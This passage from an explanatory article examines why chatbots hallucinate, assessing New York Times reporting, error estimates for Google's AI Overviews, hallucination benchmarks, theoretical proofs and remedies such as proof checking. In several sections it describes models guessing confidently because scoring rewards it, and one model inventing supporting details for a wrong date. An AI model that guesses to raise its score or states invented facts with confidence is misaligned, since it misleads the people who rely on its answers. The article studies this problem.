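But Oumi counted a whole Overview as ungrounded if it contained a single unsupported claim, even one unrelated to the question, so longer answers would fail more often. Oumi also checked claims against the particular passages that Google's links pointed to, plus the page titles and addresses. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have drawn on other parts of the same pages.

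Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, compared Overviews with the full text of the cited pages and found that 11 percent of 98,020 claims lacked support. Oumi had found 33 percent of 4,876. The studies used different searches and judge models, but the gap is probably also partly due to how much source text each considered. The full-text check is closer to what a person can do, since anyone who follows a link can read the whole page.

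### Google's objections

Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, said that the study had "serious holes". Google pointed out that SimpleQA, which OpenAI built, contains some incorrect answers, which can cause correct Overviews to be counted as errors. Google prefers its own fact-checked version, which has about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3 points of each other on the two versions. A 3-point difference matters little for a model that gets 70 percent right, but it would be a third of a 9 percent error rate. Google's objection could therefore substantially change the estimated error rate without changing the conclusion that Overviews are right most of the time.

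Adriance also said the test "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google." He was right, because the questions are difficult requests for specific facts. Oumi also could not assess every Overview the questions produced, so the 91 percent figure covers only the 1,609 whose citations it could match to text. The others may have been more or less accurate.

### "Tens of millions" of errors an hour

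The objection about what people search for matters most for the article's most alarming number. Citing Oumi's analysis, the Times reported that Google provides tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour. The calculation needs three numbers:

wrong answers per hour = searches per hour × share showing an Overview × share of Overviews that are wrong

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. If every search produced an Overview and 9 percent of them were wrong, Google would give about 51 million wrong answers an hour. But when Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, only 13.7 percent returned an Overview. At that rate, Google would show about 78 million Overviews an hour, and about 7 million would be wrong.

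Overviews would have to appear on about 39 percent of searches to produce even 20 million errors an hour. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives up to 225 billion false summaries a year, or about 26 million an hour. That matches the Times's error rate if half of all searches show an Overview.

The estimate of 7 million is rough too. Trending searches are those currently popular or suddenly rising, so they underrepresent the routine searches people make every day. About half the searches in this sample were about sports, and Overviews appeared on less than 10 percent of those. Overviews appeared on 64.7 percent of searches worded as questions but only 9.5 percent of the rest. If questions make up a larger share of all Google searches than of trending ones, 7 million could be much too low.

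The error rate may also not apply to ordinary searches, because SimpleQA contains only hard questions and most searches are probably easier. The 7 million figure therefore combines a display rate from one unusual set of searches with an error rate from another. Google could produce a much better estimate from a random sample of real searches. Until it does, "millions an hour" is a reasonable guess, but "tens of millions" depends on an assumption the article did not state.

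### Rates in late 2026

AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is a more recent source on models answering from memory. It began with 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models have no access to search or other tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

The test's hallucination rate is easy to misread, because it leaves out every question the model got right:

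hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + abstained)

A rate of 70 percent means that when the model fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 70 percent of the time, not that 70 percent of all its answers are false. By this definition, o3's 51 percent on SimpleQA would be about 100 percent, since o3 almost never abstained.

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 46, so it answers about 22 percent of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it does not get right, is therefore about 69 percent (22 of 32).

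Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11 percent and a net score of 54, which works out to about 59 percent of questions answered correctly and less than 5 percent answered wrongly. It answers fewer questions than Fable 5.1 but makes far fewer false statements. Fable 5.1 may be more useful to someone who can check the answers, but someone who can't is better off with Gemini.

The pattern that separated o1 from o3 has recurred on a smaller scale. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 72.6 percent on the original questions, up from 63.6 percent for Fable 5. But wrong answers rose only from about 22 to 24 percent of all questions, right answers rose by about as much, from 65.4 to 67.2 percent, and the net score did not change. Anthropic's Opus 5 even improved its net score by 7 points while its hallucination rate rose by 14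 points to 50 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

Over a longer period the improvement is clear. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and got about 31 percent of the questions wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high setting, got about 49 percent wrong. In September 2026, on the same version of the test, Fable 5.1 got 24 percent wrong and answered far more questions correctly than either earlier model.

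Google's models changed even more. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a hallucination rate of 88 percent for Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. A year later, the rate for Gemini 4 Carbon was 11 percent. By then, Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. But removing questions that a model answers correctly doesn't affect its hallucination rate, so the change probably explains little of the drop.

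## Why does Metz say chatbots make things up, and is he right?

Metz's basic explanation has hardly changed since 2023. A language model learns to guess the next word from text that includes many false statements, and it combines patterns from that text into new sentences that can be false even when the original statements were true. He also reported that a long conversation can pull a chatbot toward whatever its user seems to want. Later research supports most of this, but not his stronger claim in 2025 that these systems cannot decide what is true.

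### Next words, bad data and new combinations

Metz's February 2023 article, much of which the newsletter site Naavi reposted, compares a language model to the autocomplete on a phone. The model might complete "Tom Cruise is a" with "actor". Because it learns from the internet, it also picks up falsehoods there. But Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Metz that bad text was not the only cause. Models trained solely on peer-reviewed papers might still write scientific nonsense, since they produce new sentences instead of copying old ones. "Nothing is preventing them from doing this," she said.

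Errors in summaries are good evidence for Mitchell's view. A model in Vectara's test wrote that Manny Pacquiao was a fan of Mark Wahlberg, but the article it was summarizing correctly said that Wahlberg was a fan of Pacquiao. Since the error didn't require a false web page, bad data can't be the only cause, though it may still matter a lot when a chatbot answers from memory.

Metz's March newsletter in The New York Times compared chatbots to jazz musicians who riff on every song ever written and sometimes "play wrong notes with absolute confidence". The comparison captures how chatbots recombine existing material, but it doesn't help explain why they rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong and often get an obscure researcher's wrong.

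### The mirror

The idea that chatbots mirror their users came from Terry Sejnowski, a neuroscientist and AI pioneer. He compared them to the Mirror of Erised in the Harry Potter books, which shows people what they most desire. Metz explained that a chatbot guesses the next word from the whole exchange, including the user's words, so the user's influence grows as the conversation gets longer. Microsoft responded to the Bing chatbot's hostile replies by limiting the length of conversations.

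The Salk Institute's *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (2023) gives one of Sejnowski's examples. He asked GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. According to the institute, GPT-3 would have called the idea nonsense if the user had first told it to reply "nonsense" to nonsensical questions. Sejnowski presented the idea that chatbots mirror their users as a hypothesis. In the San Diego Business Journal's *La Jolla Scientist Calls Chatbot Behavior 'Terra Incognita'*, he said the network has learned from people with many personas and has to adopt one of them to respond.

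This is a plausible account of how a user's tone and false assumptions end up in the replies, but it explains much less about ordinary factual errors. The Times's question about its first report on artificial intelligence contained no false assumption and didn't follow a long conversation, yet ChatGPT still invented an article. Shorter chats probably did more to curb Bing's hostility than to reduce its mistakes. The Channel example is more useful for the remedy it suggests, which is to give the model an acceptable alternative to making up an answer.

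### Facts that appear only once

In November 2023, nine months after Mitchell's remark, Kalai and Vempala proved a version of her point in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They cite Weise and Metz's article as an example of press coverage of the problem. Their result applies to models that have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained further, for example on people's ratings. It assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things happen. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains on about 30 percent of those days.

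Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, all correct, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20 percent of any further birthday statements from the same source would be about birthdays missing from the training text. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20 percent of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. But the training text offers no clue to which of these are right, and each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. Nearly all of that 20 percent goes to false statements. In general,

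hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections are small when the training set is large and there are many more possible falsehoods than facts.

So Metz was right that a model trained only on true text can still produce falsehoods. But the result doesn't explain some of his best-known examples. Kalai and Vempala point out that titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. The same is presumably true of most published court cases. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may invent titles because it lacks the capacity to store everything. They also found no clear statistical reason for errors in summaries, since a system could check each summary against its source and discard the bad ones.

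Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to other errors. They imagine a test in which a model sorts valid statements from an equal number of random errors. The share of the model's generated statements that are errors is at least twice its error rate on this test, apart from correction terms that are often small. For birthdays it has never seen, the model can only guess, so it sorts half of them wrong, and nearly every such birthday it generates is false.

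They also object to blaming the errors on autocomplete. People also produce one word at a time, and the proof doesn't depend on the order in which a model writes. The errors come from training a model to match the distribution of human text. Metz was therefore right to look for the cause in what the model learns to do, but comparing chatbots to phone autocomplete can wrongly suggest that writing word by word causes the errors.

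### Why guessing survives further training

Further training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about birthdays it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues argue that training often fails to do this because developers want high scores on tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit.

Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of getting a question right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, then

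expected score of a guess = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

Abstaining scores 0, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer costs a point, then

expected score of a guess = 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4

and the model should abstain. With a one-point penalty, guessing pays only when the model is more than 50 percent sure. To make it hold back unless it is 90 percent sure, the penalty has to be nine points. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to adopt such penalties and state them in the instructions.

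OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

A ranking by right answers alone puts o4-mini first, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, evidently had some way of picking out the questions it would get wrong, though the two models may differ in other ways. If o4-mini had declined half of the questions at random, it would have lost about half of its right answers, but the newer model's share of right answers was only 2 percentage points lower than o4-mini's.

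The arithmetic of guessing is beyond dispute. It is harder to establish that popular tests are the main reason models guess, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them. Other work shows that rewards matter. In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" when none of their sampled attempts at a problem was right. Hallucination, by the paper's measure, fell by 58 to 72 percent, and the models still answered 86 to 91 percent of the questions. The tests covered mathematics and common sense, so the gain on obscure facts could differ. OpenAI can also penalize wrong answers when it trains its own models, however public rankings score them.

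### Can a model tell what is true?

In May 2023, Weise and Metz wrote in The New York Times that the technology "does not decide what is true and what is not". Two years later, in the article that The Star republished, they wrote that these systems "do not – and cannot – decide" what is true. The second claim is too strong, because models have internal signals of whether they have relevant knowledge, and those signals affect what they answer.

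Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns people can interpret. They found patterns that indicate whether the model recognizes a subject, such as an athlete or a movie. Changing these patterns changed whether the chat version of the model refused to answer, which shows that they help cause refusals.

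*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. Anthropic's shorter account, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025), explains that the model declines to answer by default. When a question is about someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" signal suppresses this default and the model answers. It declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" signal, the model answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen naturally if the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

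A signal that a name is familiar doesn't show that an answer about it is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that links Barack Obama with Chicago. That link can lead to a true statement about his career there or a false statement that he was born there, and the model's internal activity looks much the same in both cases.

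They tested this on 12,293 factual prompts. For each wrong answer, they blocked information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output changed. A large change meant that the error depended on something the model had learned about the subject, as in the Obama example. This was true of 1,406 of the 8,787 wrong answers from a small version of Meta's Llama 3. Existing detectors scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors and 0.86 to 0.93 on the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training the model to refuse worked on only 33 percent of these errors, compared with 82 percent of the others.

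The links caused only 16 percent of the errors overall, but about 29 percent of those on the most popular subjects, which people presumably ask about most. The experiments used two small models and simple fill-in-the-blank prompts, so the percentages may not apply to current chatbots. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*. They found cues to truthfulness both in the flow of information from question to answer and in the generated answer itself, and used them to improve hallucination detection.

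Mitchell said in Metz's March 2023 newsletter that models "do not necessarily know if what they are generating is true or false", wording that has held up better than "cannot".

### Forgetting and compounding errors

Metz and Weise offered two explanations, both specific to reasoning models, for the rise in errors in 2025. One came from Laura Perez-Beltrachini, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, who told them that models in training "start focusing on one task – and start forgetting about others". OpenAI's o3 answered more questions correctly than o1, so this explanation doesn't fit o3 if it means forgetting facts. It fits much better if it means losing the ability to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models were worse than the ordinary models they were built from at declining unanswerable questions, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often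 expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway.

Reasoning doesn't have to cause this loss. In *AbstentionBench*, a system prompt describing when not to answer made models better at abstaining. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found more factual errors in models trained with only reinforcement learning or only worked examples, and recommends combining the two. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, says researchers still debate whether models given both kinds of training hallucinate more.

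Metz and Weise's other explanation was that a reasoning model can hallucinate at each step and that the errors compound. If each of 20 steps has a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

An error rate of 1 percent per step becomes 18 percent for the whole chain only if the errors are independent and the model never corrects one. If it corrects half of them, the chain's error rate falls to about 10 percent. Extra steps can also prevent errors. Kalai and colleagues report that when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek's ordinary V3 model answered "2" or "3" in each of ten trials, while its reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

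Compounding errors do seem to cause some hallucinations. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) traced most of the errors its researchers examined by hand to incorrect reasoning steps. The researchers suspect the cause is training that rewards only the final answer. But the steps a model writes out are an imperfect guide to what went wrong, because they may be unrelated to its answer, as Metz and Weise also reported.

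For questions of fact, the better explanation is again that models attempt more of them. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) had 14 reasoning models answer factual questions from memory at different lengths of reasoning. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned longer, the share of SimpleQA questions it answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points. For 95 percent of the new errors, it had declined to answer when it reasoned less. Two of the models hallucinated less with longer reasoning, mostly because they declined to answer more often.

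The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b also shows why the 82 percent calculation is a poor model of these errors. In one case, the model went from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure" of 2005, inventing supporting details. The wrong answer first appeared on average 46 percent of the way through the reasoning at low effort, but only 17 percent at high effort. Later steps depended heavily on an early guess, and more reasoning can't supply a birthday that the model never learned.

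### Will hallucination "never go away"?

Amr Awadallah of Vectara told Metz and Weise, "Despite our best efforts, they will always hallucinate." OpenAI disagrees in its post, arguing that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know".

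That shows hallucination isn't inevitable in principle, but hardly anyone would want to use such a system. A general chatbot can be asked anything and has to decide which questions to decline, which can be hard, as the Obama example shows. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or be unable to produce some valid output.

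Awadallah is right in a literal sense. Kalai and Vempala note that a model that gives every possible string of words some probability will sometimes produce a false one. But that probability can be tiny, so his claim doesn't show how often errors will happen. Metz and Weise's supporting argument, that these systems work by probabilities and not strict rules, has the same weakness, because a model can give a high probability to "I don't know". The claim is least convincing for summaries, the task Vectara tests, where a system can check every statement against the source. Both companies have a commercial stake in the answer.

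### The remedies

Metz reported from the start on human feedback, which trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its replies. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this training makes chatbots repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, so it helps with the false text that Metz worried about. It probably helps less with obscure facts, because raters can't tell that a plausible date is wrong unless they look it up.

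Search, which Microsoft used for Bing's chatbot, addresses missing knowledge by giving the model text to work from. But Kalai and colleagues point out that when the search fails, a model trained to guess will still guess. The wrong answers in Google's AI Overviews show that models also make errors when search results are available.

Formal proof checking offers a much stronger guarantee. *Is math the path to chatbots that don't make stuff up?* (2024), a Times article from September 2024 reprinted by the Star, describes Harmonic, a start-up whose Aristotle system writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The reprint names no reporter, but Metz later covered the company under his own byline. Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, gave Aristotle a 10-by-10 table of numbers and asked whether the largest of the row minimums could exceed the smallest of the column maximums.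 Aristotle answered no and proved it. The answer is no because any row's minimum is at most the number where that row crosses a given column, which is at most that column's maximum.

Researchers have since used the method for much more than puzzles. When the article was published, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved four of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Aristotle later reached gold-medal level, and The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* reports that Harmonic published Lean-checked proofs of all its solutions. AI systems have also solved open research problems. Metz's *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can* covers one posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though some experts considered the solution close to earlier human work.

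The Cognitive Revolution's *Mathematical Superintelligence* explains that Lean confirms that every step follows from explicit premises and accepted rules of logic. It doesn't confirm that the premises are true, or that the formal statement matches what the user asked. For example, no axiom implies that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1986. Someone would have to enter the date as a premise, and Lean would also accept a wrong date, such as 1987.

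David Silver of Google DeepMind acknowledged this limit in the 2024 article but argued that "truth can come from the world". A system with access to measurements could check the speed of sound, for example, but a chatbot needs a reliable record to check when a museum opened, because no measurement will show that. The Wikipedia article that Google's Overview linked to gave both years.
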